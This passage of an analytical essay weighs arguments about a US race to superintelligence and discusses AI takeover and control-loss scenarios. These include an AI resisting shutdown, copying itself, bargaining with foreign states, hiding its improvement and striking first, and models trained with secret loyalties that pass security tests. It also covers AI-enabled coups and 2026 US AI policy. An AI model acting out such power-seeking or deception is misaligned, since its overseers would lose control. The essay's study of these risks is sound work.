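A rival might also attack before the leader pulled too far ahead. States have fought preventive wars when they feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage, as Rendall and colleagues point out. They doubt that AI would readily provoke such a war. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine a government bombing a nuclear-armed state's data centres over an activity that looks harmless. But the danger would grow if a rival's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion, and they note that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis.

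Aschenbrenner expected "tremendous" incentives to strike first, because a trailing state would have only a limited time before the leader's advantage became permanent. The deal he proposes is partly meant to prevent a last-ditch attack. But Washington would make its offer once its victory had become clear, which is when China would have the most to fear from waiting. China would also have to trust a promise of non-interference from a country that might soon be able to break it with few consequences. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might help states make binding commitments, which would make the deal much more believable, but nobody can count on that yet.

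### Whether the leader would spend it on safety

Even if the lead lasted, the US government would have to decide to give up part of it. Aschenbrenner assumed that the United States would treat safety as an important goal. Rendall and colleagues reply that the Trump administration has announced that it wants "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern for whether an ASI would be aligned. They add that in early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency set out to dismiss all federal employees on probation, which meant losing most of the government's AI staff, including people who worked on safety.

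The administration has since done more than one would expect from that record. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators, and he praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But these measures reduce the United States' lead little or not at all, so they don't show whether a president would order a six-month delay.

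Aschenbrenner's own premises make that order harder to give. If a few months could decide who dominates the world, then giving up six months is an enormous sacrifice, and a president would probably have to make it because of warnings that nobody could prove. She would also be unsure how far behind China was. Aschenbrenner could answer that this is why a long lead matters, since a country two years ahead can lose six months and still be safe from its rival. That answer works if the country knows it is two years ahead, but a president who thought the lead might be anywhere between six months and two years would have good reason not to give up any of it.

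She might also use up the whole lead without finding a solution. Aschenbrenner writes that two years would be enough time, but his chapter on the race has no estimate of how long alignment would take. He and Amodei both express confidence that people can solve the problem. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* argues that research on deceptive behaviour in AI systems has weakened the case for this optimism, and that Aschenbrenner's proposed government takeover of the leading laboratories depends on AI staying controllable.

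In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks why anyone should assume that the United States will still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh industry, energy, alliances and everything else that makes a country strong. Defenders of racing would answer that alignment will keep it under control. But the more powerful they expect ASI to be, the more alignment has to achieve, and the harder it is to believe that the state will stay in control. An ASI only modestly better than human experts would be easier to control, but there would be less reason to race for it.

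The third step, about authoritarian rivals, also has a problem. Rendall and colleagues accept that the fear of permanent tyranny is reasonable, but point out that an American monopoly could also empower a dictator at home. Aschenbrenner himself expects that the temptation to use such power would be terrible, and hopes that Americans can rely on the wisdom of the men who wrote their constitution.

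### What the winner would do next

In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, Gwern asks advocates of racing what would happen if the United States built AGI a year before China. Other countries would learn that AGI is possible and have reason to hurry, so they would start to catch up by copying and stealing. The United States could try to cripple their programmes by hacking. It could lobby the United Nations to ban rival AGIs and bomb any country that built one. It could buy China off by sharing or licensing the technology, or it could do nothing and enjoy a year of very fast growth. Gwern doubts that governments would take the drastic options. He argues that saying the AGIs will think of something doesn't answer the question if the winner is unwilling to carry out any plan that would work.

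Gwern thinks the leaders of the Manhattan Project should have asked the same question once it was obvious that they had no serious rival. The American bomb ensured that the Soviet Union would want one too. A nuclear attack on Moscow, which the mathematician John von Neumann suggested, could in theory have preserved the American monopoly, but the United States was never going to launch one.

Aschenbrenner and Amodei's answer is to offer rivals a share of the benefits from a position of strength. This resembles Gwern's option of buying China off, but adds a threat. Whether China would accept depends on whether it expects to catch up. A year's lead might grow if the leader's AI systems were improving themselves, and Amodei suggested in January 2025 that a temporary lead could become durable this way. If the lead were shrinking, China could refuse the deal and wait. The plan therefore needs an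 intelligence explosion fast enough to keep China behind but slow enough for the Americans to pause partway through and check that they are still in control.

### If only one side holds back

Defenders of racing can accept much of this criticism and still ask what their critics would do instead. If the United States stopped alone, a Chinese programme could carry on, and the world might get an ASI from a less careful builder. Bauschard thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it, but agrees with him that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. On this view, an American project might well end badly, but the United States would at least have some influence over how it was built.

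Mateusz replies that this mixes up separate claims. Even if an AI could provide a decisive advantage, and the United States would benefit from having it and could build it soon, racing could still be a mistake because of how other countries would react. At the end of an arms race, the United States could be stronger than China but worse off than if neither had raced. Advocates of racing usually avoid this difficulty by saying that China would race anyway. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that Aschenbrenner's account of the world is not neutral and makes the dangerous race he describes more likely.

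Much therefore depends on what China would do if the Americans slowed down. The public evidence suggests that ASI is not the Chinese government's goal today, so some American restraint would be less risky than Aschenbrenner assumed. There would still be some risk, because Chinese companies would keep improving their models and the government could change its mind. Since restraint by one side doesn't stop the other, the leader has a reason to stay ahead, but that doesn't require going as fast as possible. A country with a year's lead could slow down for several months and still be ahead, and Aschenbrenner's own argument implies that it should.

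Amodei's plan would use export controls to hold China back while American companies slowed down, so the United States could take more time without losing its lead. But making the slowdown global would require China's cooperation, and Beijing has already objected to the export controls.

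## The view that the AI system takes control from its builder

Aguirre expects that whoever wins a race to ASI will lose control of it soon after. In *Control Inversion*, he argues that AI gives people power while it is a tool, but increasingly absorbs power as it becomes more intelligent, general and autonomous. Winning the race would only determine who released it. In *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he writes that if humanity loses control to AI, Washington loses control of the United States and the Communist Party loses control of China.

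Aguirre argues that control is a contest people would lose to a more capable opponent, that even a cooperative AI would be too fast and too complex for anyone to supervise, and that competition pushes companies and governments to weaken their safeguards. Only the first argument depends on the AI wanting something its builder doesn't, so a state can't answer the other two just by solving alignment.

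### Control as a contest

A government needs to overrule its ASI only when the ASI would otherwise act against the government's wishes, which makes the two opponents. Aguirre thinks people would then lose whatever constraints they had on the ASI at the start. Rendall and colleagues compare people in that position to small children trying to control an adult. An ASI could spread copies of itself over the internet, persuade its operators to leave it on, or break into critical systems to gain bargaining power. Rendall and colleagues also quote Lukas Gloor's suggestion that it could send its source code to foreign governments that have little to lose and promise to help them dominate the world. Some government would probably accept during a race.

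As the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a melted nuclear reactor does terrible damage, but it doesn't try to stop people from cleaning it up. An AI that had escaped control might try to stop people from containing it, so a government would have to treat it more like an enemy agent inside the programme than like an accident.

All this assumes that the AI has some reason to resist.

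### Why an AI might want power

The usual explanation starts with training. In reinforcement learning, trainers reward an AI system for behaviour they like. They can see what the system does but mostly don't know why, and Rendall and colleagues note that many different goals can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a government trains an AI to write intelligence reports and rewards it whenever its analysts judge a report to be accurate. The AI might learn to aim at accuracy, at reports that analysts will believe, or at high marks. As long as the analysts can check the facts, all three aims lead to the same reports. They lead to different reports when the AI covers something the analysts can't check, which is the work a government would most want an ASI to do.

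Rendall and colleagues cite Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, on the danger that an AI will behave very differently once it leaves its training environment. Yudkowsky and Soares titled their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Rendall and colleagues are less certain, and say none of these outcomes is inevitable.

A more intelligent AI would probably understand better what its trainers meant, but Aguirre argues that it might still not care. Some psychopaths, for example, fully understand what other people consider right and can act accordingly when it suits them.

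A mistaken goal is more dangerous because power helps with almost any goal, an idea known as instrumental convergence. An AI that wants to cure diseases, win a war or collect high marks will do better with more computers and money, and it will fail if somebody shuts it down first. Aguirre compares it to a company that sets out only to make a profit and ends up lobbying politicians and keeping secrets. Rendall and colleagues compare the idea to neorealism, the theory that states seek power because they need it to survive, whatever else they want. An AI could harm people without hating them. Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking's example of a person who has nothing against ants but floods an anthill to build a hydroelectric plant.

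*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) adds that an AI might come to want power for its own sake, as some people do, if gaining power had repeatedly helped it earn rewards.

### What the power-seeking argument has to prove

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that an AI may find power useful and still not pursue it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI might also want only limited power, just as most people want a salary but few would rob a bank to get more, and hardly anyone wants permanent control of humanity. Anyone who predicts a takeover must show that AI systems would want power so much, and care so little about the consequences, that they would disempower everyone to get it.

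Researchers have tried to prove parts of the argument mathematically. In a 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares, the universe consists of separate regions, and a superintelligent agent tries to maximise their total value by its own standards. It moves resources to wherever they add most value, so it is willing to take them from any region it doesn't care about, which endangers anyone who lives there. But the model assumes the agent's indifference, and much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether an ASI would be indifferent to people.

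Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that any desirable reward function, the rule that determines which behaviour earns a reward, can be transformed into many undesirable ones. Thorstad replies that this result assumes almost nothing about the designers, who don't choose reward functions blindly. He also objects to the "wise fool" in the theorems, an agent clever enough to defeat humanity but too simple to understand any reason not to. Some of the threats in the theorems also have easy technical fixes.

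Thorstad observes that Turner's theorems concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, not gaining power. This seems to be a good objection to using them as evidence of a coming AI takeover, though he doesn't show that a takeover is unlikely. But a government that couldn't shut down its ASI would already have lost control of it in an important respect, even if the ASI never tried to rule anyone.

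### When taking power would pay

In a later series of essays, *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith admits he left instrumental convergence too vague in some of his earlier work. An AI with some reason to seek power may have stronger reasons not to. He sets out three groups of conditions an AI would have to meet before it sought power in the way people fear.

The first group of conditions concerns agency. The AI must be able to make plans, act on them, stick to them and consider plans that involve taking power. The second group concerns motivation. The AI must care about outcomes in the world over a long enough period for power to be useful. An AI with ten minutes to finish a piece of code may not have time to steal more computers. Carlsmith expects AI systems to meet most of these conditions by default, because companies want AI that can carry out long projects. A government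 that wants an ASI to plan its grand strategy would want the same abilities.

The remaining condition is that taking power must look better overall to the AI than its best alternative. Carlsmith is much less sure about this condition. His example is an employee who could steal $10 million by hacking into her company's payment system. She has an even chance of getting away with it, but she would then have to live in hiding. Her choice depends on how much she wants the money, how much she minds lying and stealing, how much she fears failure, and how happy she is in her job.

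Carlsmith gives no formula, but one can express the idea roughly by saying that she steals if

p(A − I) − (1 − p)F > S

Here p is her chance of success, A is what the money is worth to her, I is how much she minds the theft itself, F is how bad failure would be, and S is the value of carrying on as normal. Suppose A is 10, I is 2, F is 12 and S is 0. With an even chance of success she would lose 2 on average, so she would stay honest. She would steal only if her chance rose above 60%. If she liked her job more, so that S was 5, she would need a chance above 85%.

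If an ASI could take over the world easily and in many different ways, its chance of success would be close to 1, so fear of failure would not deter it. Its inhibitions would also matter less, because it could probably find a way to take over that it didn't mind. Even a slight preference for having power would then be enough to motivate a takeover.

People who favor racing want a superintelligent AI (ASI) because it could overpower a nuclear-armed rival. But an ASI that could do that could probably also overpower the government that built it, whose computers it already runs on. The more decisive an advantage the state expects from its ASI, the less it can rely on the risk of failure to deter the ASI from trying to take control.

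Carlsmith thinks it "disturbingly plausible" that the first ASI would have such an advantage if AI improved very fast, but he doesn't take it for granted. Somewhat weaker AI systems would already exist by then. Some would belong to competitors, while others would work for the same developer and could help to guard the new system, though they might side with it instead. Carlsmith expects that unless people had a great deal of success in restricting what AI systems can do, they would keep their power only because those systems chose not to take it.

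Researchers disagree about how likely this is. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI, superintelligent or not, would emerge by 2043. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence the same year and found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI posed a large existential risk or that it posed none.

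### Why either side might strike first

A government and an AI might fight even if both would rather cooperate. Goldstein (2025), a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, explores this possibility in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* with the kind of bargaining model political scientists use to explain wars between states. War harms both sides, so there is usually a deal that both would prefer to war. They may still fight if they disagree about who would win, or if they can't trust each other to keep the deal.

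Suppose that a government and an AI both want control of computing resources worth 100. The government has a 70% chance of winning a fight, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. The government can therefore expect 60 from a fight, and the AI can expect 20. Both would do better with any deal that gave the government between 60 and 80. But if the AI mistakenly puts its own chance of winning at 60%, it expects 50 from a fight. The two sides then expect a total of 110 from fighting, so no division of the 100 would satisfy both.

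Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely between people and AI. People find AI capabilities hard to measure and AI systems hard to interpret, and the two sides would analyse information differently.

Even if the government and the AI agreed about the odds, they might not trust each other. Suppose the AI is improving, and next year it will have a 90% chance of winning. It will then expect 80 from a fight, so the government can expect to keep at most 20. Unless the AI can commit to not using its future strength, the government may prefer to attack now, while it can still expect 60. The AI can predict this, so it has a reason to strike first or to hide how fast it is improving. Goldstein names shifts in power and sudden jumps in AI capability as sources of this problem, and an intelligence explosion would involve both.

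Goldstein's paper is about AGI with roughly human abilities, and the argument probably fits that stage best. A government facing a true ASI would have little chance of winning and little to bargain with. The argument also applies only if the two sides have conflicting aims, since an AI that didn't mind being shut down would have no reason to fight. But a government that couldn't tell whether its AI minded might attack it anyway.

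### Training an AI to accept correction

Developers might avoid the conflict by training AI systems to accept correction. An AI's values would not have to be perfect as long as it let people change them.

Carlsmith supports a version of this. He distinguishes motivation control, which shapes what an AI wants, from option control, which shapes what it can do. He thinks researchers concentrate too much on the extremes, such as an AI they could trust with unlimited power or restraints that would hold however bad its motives were. Societies prevent crime both by teaching children that stealing is wrong and by making it hard to get away with. Similarly, a developer could train an AI to dislike resisting its overseers and make resistance likely to fail. In the formula for the employee, training raises I and security lowers p, and neither has to be perfect.

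This seems the best hope for a state that wants to stay in control, at least while its AI systems are not far beyond human ability. But the problem with training applies here too. An AI that accepts every correction in tests may want its overseers to be able to correct it, or it may have worked out that they would notice if it resisted. The two behave alike until the AI is strong enough to resist successfully. Aguirre accepts that people could conceivably make AGI completely obedient, but says that nobody knows how. He adds that developers already train chatbots to refuse certain requests, so they aren't aiming for complete obedience anyway.

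AI companies plan to have each generation of AI help to align the next. Aguirre compares this to a first-grader who is charmed by a potted fern into looking after it. The child writes instructions for a second-grader, who writes some for a third-grader, and so on through college graduates and managers to the chief executive of General Motors. Every handover might seem to go well, but General Motors will look after the fern only if its executives and shareholders happen to care about ferns. The comparison is a little unfair, because people, unlike a fern, can test whether each step has worked. But their tests become less useful as the AI systems exceed their understanding.

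### The slow chief executive

Aguirre argues that even if training gave a state an ASI that sincerely wanted its government to direct and correct it, the government would not be in control, because it couldn't keep up. He compares the government to a chief executive who experiences time at one fiftieth of the rate of her company.

In one of her eight-hour days, each member of the company's staff does 400 hours of work, or ten forty-hour weeks. If she takes ten minutes to answer an email, the sender has waited more than eight hours. If she takes a five-day week off, she misses 2,000 hours of work by each member of staff, or about a year.

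She also can't read fast enough. At five minutes a page, she can read 96 pages in a day. If the company has a thousand employees, they do 400,000 hours of work in that time. Each page therefore has to cover more than 4,000 hours, and somebody else must decide what to put on it.

The head of the company can lose control even if all her staff are loyal. They can't stop for weeks whenever they need a decision, so they settle the small questions themselves, write procedures for the bigger ones and tell her afterwards. Clark describes well-meaning employees finding bureaucratic ways around her until the company can run without waiting for her.

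Aguirre's figure of fifty is not a measurement, and he has used others. In his 2025 essay the company runs a hundred times faster than its chief executive, and in an interview for the podcast Clearer Thinking's *AI* (2025) he imagined himself running a thousand times faster than the interviewer. At that speed, he would do about four years of work in one of the interviewer's working days. If somebody asked him to invent a fusion reactor, he would soon need to know whether it should produce 10 or 100 gigawatts. Waiting for an answer would delay him so much that he would probably decide for himself.

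Speed alone doesn't make control impossible. Stock exchanges trade far faster than any regulator can think, but rules set in advance halt trading when prices fall too far. A government could also make its ASI wait for approval before every important step. Aguirre accepts that a system which has to keep coming back for instructions runs at human speed, and argues that it is then no longer autonomous. So a state can keep control by giving up speed, but speed is much of the reason a state in a race wants an ASI. An ASI working at fifty times human speed would lose the equivalent of ten weeks of human work each time it waited one working day for approval.

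Complexity is harder to deal with than speed. The slow chief executive could understand any of her company's decisions if she had enough time, but a government might never understand some of an ASI's decisions. Aguirre asks his readers to imagine that they are a newly built AGI, loyal to a creator who is a potted fern. The fern has left some notes and will answer one question a week. Even the most loyal AGI in that position would have to make most of the decisions itself.

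Aguirre supports this with Ashby's law of requisite variety, which he summarises as saying that a controller needs as many knobs and dials as the system it controls has degrees of freedom. That is too strict, because it implies that nobody could control a car with a steering wheel and a few pedals. A driver needs only enough control to handle whatever might stop her reaching her destination. Aguirre says only that the impossibility of controlling ASI "approaches a mathematical fact", since the formal results are less thorough than those in pure mathematics. Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI, and that nobody has formally established that they can. But a state might manage with less than full control if it kept control of the things it cared about most.

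### Giving orders to something far more intelligent

Even a government that could keep up with an obedient ASI would have to tell it what to do. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer asks whether people could give an ASI sensible instructions, even if it would obey them. It would have options that nobody had thought of, and human concepts might not fit them. No human can give an example of something no human could think of, so he imagines that ants have somehow made humans serve them and writes seven short memoirs by the human servants.

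In the first, the humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters, but they never study disease, so they can't help when the ants start dying. In the second, the humans get their satisfaction from killing anteaters. They set up vast anteater farms and release the animals beside the colonies so that they can spear them, and the ants never find out why there are so many anteaters.

Other ants are more careful. Some let the humans study disease but allow them to act only in ways that ants can recognise, so the humans can lead an infected ant away from the colony but can't use an antifungal. Others accept only advice, but the humans can't explain infection to an ant. One group of humans must treat the Ant Hill as sacred, so they fill other planets with laboratories to protect it but never take an ant into space. In the last memoir, a council tries to work out what the ants would want if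 they understood everything that humans understand. It decides to send some ants away at close to the speed of light, so they can watch other colonies develop faster.

If ants gave humans narrow instructions, they would waste most of what humans could do for them, but broad instructions would leave humans to decide what is good for ants. A government that told an ASI to keep the country secure would have the same difficulty. It could insist on measures its generals understood and get better versions of what it already had. Or it could let the ASI work out what security required, and then it might be unable to tell whether the result was what it had asked for.

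The humans in the memoirs sincerely try to do what the ants want, except perhaps on the anteater farms, so they are not misaligned in the usual sense. Conitzer suggests that aligning an ASI really well may be "philosophy-complete", meaning that anyone who could do it could also solve every other problem in philosophy. He borrows the term from computer science, where researchers who can't solve a "complete" problem exactly often find a solution that is good enough. He thinks people might find a good enough way to align an ASI, perhaps over a long period of reflection, if they can avoid a race.

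But the gap between an ASI and people might be smaller than the gap between people and ants. Conitzer says that many alignment researchers seem to have this in mind. For example, an AI might understand every subject about as well as a very talented person could understand one after a lifetime of study. People could follow its reasoning with enough effort, and their instructions would still be meaningful. He doubts that AI would stop at that level.

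The political scientist James Fearon asks how anyone can "constructively define" something that, by hypothesis, nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues, who quote him, interpret this as a reason for discounting the threat. They reply that a thing can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Before modern medicine, people would have found viruses hard to imagine, yet biological warfare has turned out to be a real risk.

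That is a fair reply, but Fearon's doubt still weakens the arguments about ants and ferns, which depend on a huge gap that nobody can describe. It weakens the argument about the slow chief executive less, because people can measure how much faster an AI works than its supervisors. It also weakens the case for racing, because if nobody can say what an ASI would be like, nobody can be confident that it would obey its builder and defeat China.

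### How a race wears away safeguards

Aguirre doesn't think a controllable ASI is impossible in principle. Engineers might build one if they took extreme care, increased its abilities gradually, and formally verified it, meaning they proved its important properties mathematically. He says this would require an almost complete reversal of current priorities.

In a race, builders have strong reasons to neglect safety. Rendall and colleagues argue that AGI is faster and easier to develop without regard for it. Racing also leaves less time and money for safety research, makes rivals less willing to cooperate on it, and encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for outsiders to discuss the risks. They cite a 2020 study that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. A careless builder may finish first even if most builders are careful.

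Users face similar pressure. A commander whose enemy relies on AI to make fast decisions can't spend an hour checking each recommendation from his own system. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks, predicts that companies and governments will adopt whichever AI agents best help them beat their rivals, and that these agents will tend to be deceptive and power-seeking. They would persuade their overseers to give them more freedom, and make themselves essential to power grids and financial systems so that they would be hard to switch off.

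The claim about deception is open to question. A government wants an AI agent that deceives its enemies, but would presumably get rid of one that it caught deceiving its own officials. It might not catch a skilful deceiver, though, especially if it was too rushed to check. An AI can also become indispensable without deceiving anyone. If a country's electricity depends on an ASI, its government will hesitate to switch the ASI off, whether or not it is well aligned.

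States could do more about this argument than about Aguirre's other two, because it depends on how they behave. A country that wasn't racing could make its ASI wait for approval and keep it out of the power grid, and would lose little except time. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to have a long lead so that it would have time for this sort of care. But Aguirre believes that people are far closer to building ASI than to knowing how to control it. If he is right, a six-month pause is unlikely to be long enough, and the winner of the race will have an ASI that it can't overrule.

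## The view that a small group inside the country takes control

A particular person, rather than a whole country, has to give an AI system its orders. That person might be a president, the head of an agency or an executive at the company that built the system. A perfectly obedient ASI would carry out that person's orders whether or not they served the public. People who hold this view therefore worry about what happens if engineers succeed in making an ASI obedient. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, complains that fears of malicious superintelligence have overshadowed such political dangers.

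AI developers have worried for years that a small group could take control. In 2017, OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote to Elon Musk, a fellow co-founder, to oppose a company structure that would let him "become a dictator" if he chose to, according to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026).

### Power abroad is also power at home

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) respond to people who want the United States to win the race so that democracy will survive. They accept for the sake of argument that ASI would let one state overpower all the others. They argue that an ASI that could defeat the armed forces of China and Russia could also defeat the American army and police. The few people who commanded it could dominate the rest of the country, and a coup would be far more likely to succeed.

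*Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (AI Frontiers, 2025), a shorter version of the argument, asks how Congress could oversee an agency that controlled an ASI, or how courts could enforce their rulings. Courts have no troops, so they depend on officials to obey them. James Madison, who helped write the American constitution, wanted each branch of government to have both the means and the motive to resist the others. If one official commanded an ASI, the other branches would still have the motive to resist but would lack the means.

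*By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* gives the example of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, building the first artificial superintelligence (ASI). The head of the training programme decides to seize power. The president could order his arrest, but anyone sent to arrest him would have to get past the ASI.

The argument depends on what kind of advantage ASI provides. The United States has had nuclear weapons since 1945, and no president has used them to overpower Congress. But nuclear weapons are no use for arresting senators or spying on journalists, and it takes thousands of people to maintain and guard them. An ASI could be very useful for both purposes and might need hardly anyone to run it. If it only made American missile defences impenetrable, however, the country would gain a great deal of power over China without making it easier for anyone to overpower Congress.

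The argument also assumes that only a few people would command the ASI, which doesn't follow from the ASI being powerful. If every important order needed the consent of the president, Congress and the courts, an ASI would concentrate power no more than the American government already does. Katzke and Futerman think a race makes such an arrangement unlikely, because a government in a hurry would develop ASI in secret and without asking the public. By the time voters understood what ASI meant, a few people would already be in charge of it.

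Katzke and Futerman draw on a 2024 essay by the political scientist Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh about republicanism, the tradition that seeks to protect the public by limiting despotic power. Deudney argues in *Bounding Power* that security means avoiding two extremes, anarchy and hierarchy. People are in danger if nobody restrains violence, but also if one ruler restrains everyone else and nobody restrains the ruler. Advocates of racing want to escape the dangers of anarchy between states by putting their own country at the top. On Deudney's view, the winning country's citizens would then have to fear the hierarchy too, since most of them would not be at the top of it.

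Katzke and Futerman take up the essay's worry that ASI would be such a great source of power that it is hard to believe any limit on it would be effective. Without an effective limit, they write, the best one could hope for might be "enlightened despotism". But republics have rarely tried to keep the state weak. The American government can destroy most of the world's cities, yet its citizens are fairly safe from it because no one person controls all its parts. So whether several institutions can share command of an ASI matters more than how powerful it is.

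### How a coup could succeed without soldiers

Anyone trying to seize power has always needed soldiers to join the plot or at least stay in their barracks, and officials to keep the country running afterwards. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to take over in Moscow, but their coup collapsed within three days, partly because special forces would not storm the Russian parliament building. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI could let plotters do without this help, even in established democracies.

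A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that were loyal only to him. He could begin legally, by automating the army to save money or keep up with China and having the new systems obey the chain of command, which ends with him. *Liberty by Design* describes the checks a country would lose if it fully automated its army and ministries. Most soldiers would refuse to fire on civilians, which limits what a commander can do with them. Employees sometimes refuse illegal instructions, and those who comply may later tell the press.

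A few people at an AI company might also train a system to be secretly loyal to them while still passing every security test. If that system helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them. If the army then used the system in its robots, the robots could carry out a coup years later, and an executive behind the plot would need neither public office nor supporters in the military. The plotters wouldn't have to compromise the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the other forces from intervening.

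A few people could also keep the most capable AI for themselves. If nobody else had a system as good at weapons design, planning, persuasion and hacking, they could build up their power for months before doing anything obviously illegal. Their opponents would have only weaker AI to help them find out what was happening. This complicates Aschenbrenner's plan, because the long lead he wanted for safety work would also be a long period in which nobody could match the people in charge of the leading project.

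Davidson and his co-authors recommend that AI developers write rules against helping with coups and make their systems follow those rules no matter who gives the orders. Developers should also check their systems for secret loyalties, protect them from tampering and share their best capabilities with several independent groups. Governments should set out what they may legitimately use advanced AI for, supervise the leading projects more closely and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. If two companies supplied the army's robots, for example, a plotter at one company would still face the other company's robots.

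A secret loyalty would be as hard to find by testing as any other hidden aim. Investigators would have a better chance of finding the people responsible, because a plotter has to alter the training data or the code, whereas no one plants the bad goals that an AI develops by accident. A company can record who made each change and require a colleague to approve it. These safeguards would weaken as AI systems took over the work of training, since fewer colleagues would be there to notice anything odd.

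A LessWrong commenter on the coup report thinks a human coup would make it much easier for a misaligned AI to take power for itself. The plotters would have to trust the AI to seize the country, and they couldn't easily use other people to control it while it did so. But if the AI took over and then handed power to the plotters, that would be some evidence that it was obedient. So a small group might rule securely through an ASI, or it might remove everyone who could have stopped the ASI and then lose control of it.

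### The American government and the AI companies in 2026

The small group could be in the government or in a company. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) uses the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea that a free society occupies a narrow corridor between a despotic state and an absent one. AGI could make a state despotic by helping it watch and control its citizens. It could also weaken the state by giving private groups so much power that the government loses its legitimacy. American politics in 2026 offered some evidence of both dangers.

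Early in the year, the Pentagon wanted unrestricted use of Anthropic's models. According to the Al Habtoor Research Centre, the company refused to let them be used for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by declaring Anthropic a supply chain risk, which effectively barred defence contractors from using its technology, and the dispute went to two federal courts. The refusal could be described as a private company dictating to an elected government, but the company was also declining to help with something it thought dangerous, as a reluctant general might once have done.

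In June President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. It created a clearinghouse for information about software flaws, and a framework under which companies could let the government examine their most advanced models before release. An analysis in Just Security pointed out that both were voluntary. It argued that the president couldn't lawfully have required companies to get a licence without statutory authority, and that the courts would have stopped him if he had tried.

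On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The Brennan Center (2026) described a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. The government was therefore able to take a commercial model off the market for nearly three weeks without a new law, but it didn't gain possession of the models or any say in how Anthropic trained the next ones.

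Two weeks later OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company as saying that this should not become "the long-term default". Lee's *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026) took the news as a sign that the administration had a policy for the whole industry and hadn't merely singled out Anthropic. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) likewise called the arrangement an involuntary licensing regime.

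Just Security may have been right about the courts, but a company that wants to stay on good terms with the government may agree to demands that no court would have enforced. The James Madison Institute warns that an administration that controls a company's access to revenue can extract concessions from it. For instance, officials deciding whether to let a company sell a model could ask for a version without its usual restrictions.

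Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* agrees, but calls the administration's system arbitrary. Anthropic had annoyed officials a few months before, and without published rules, outsiders can't easily tell whether officials are blocking a model because it is dangerous or to punish the company that made it.

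In early August, the administration reportedly finished its framework for government access to AI models before release but declined to publish it, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The Lawfare article reports that the June order called for access up to 30 days before release. Officials would then have time to find dangers and ask for a delay, but the company would still decide what to build and, formally, whether to take part. A group that planned to seize power with an AI wouldn't need to release it, so unless the framework also covers models that companies use only internally, it does little to prevent a plot inside a company.

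On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, which the Director of National Intelligence chairs. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by the end of the year each company must set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. Standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards are due in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

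The accord lets the government set deadlines and embarrass companies that miss them, but it includes no penalties. Each company hires its own auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a giant loophole in the accord and asks who audits the auditors, though her own firm sells such audits. The White House has considered giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Good auditors might find a secret loyalty that an executive had hidden in a model. But the commitments are about how companies behave, so they would not stop a president from misusing an AI system that worked as he wished.

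By December 2026, the government could keep a company's model off the market but couldn't direct its development. This division of power is a check of sorts, although nobody designed it and Congress had little part in it. A national project could remove it by making the same officials responsible for building the ASI, judging its safety and deciding how to use it.

Some people would accept control by a small group for the sake of beating China. *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) replies that the United States can beat China at frontier AI but not at centralisation, which has no domestic downside for an authoritarian government. This is a good reason to doubt that centralising would help, but it isn't conclusive, because the Manhattan Project was highly centralised and it worked.

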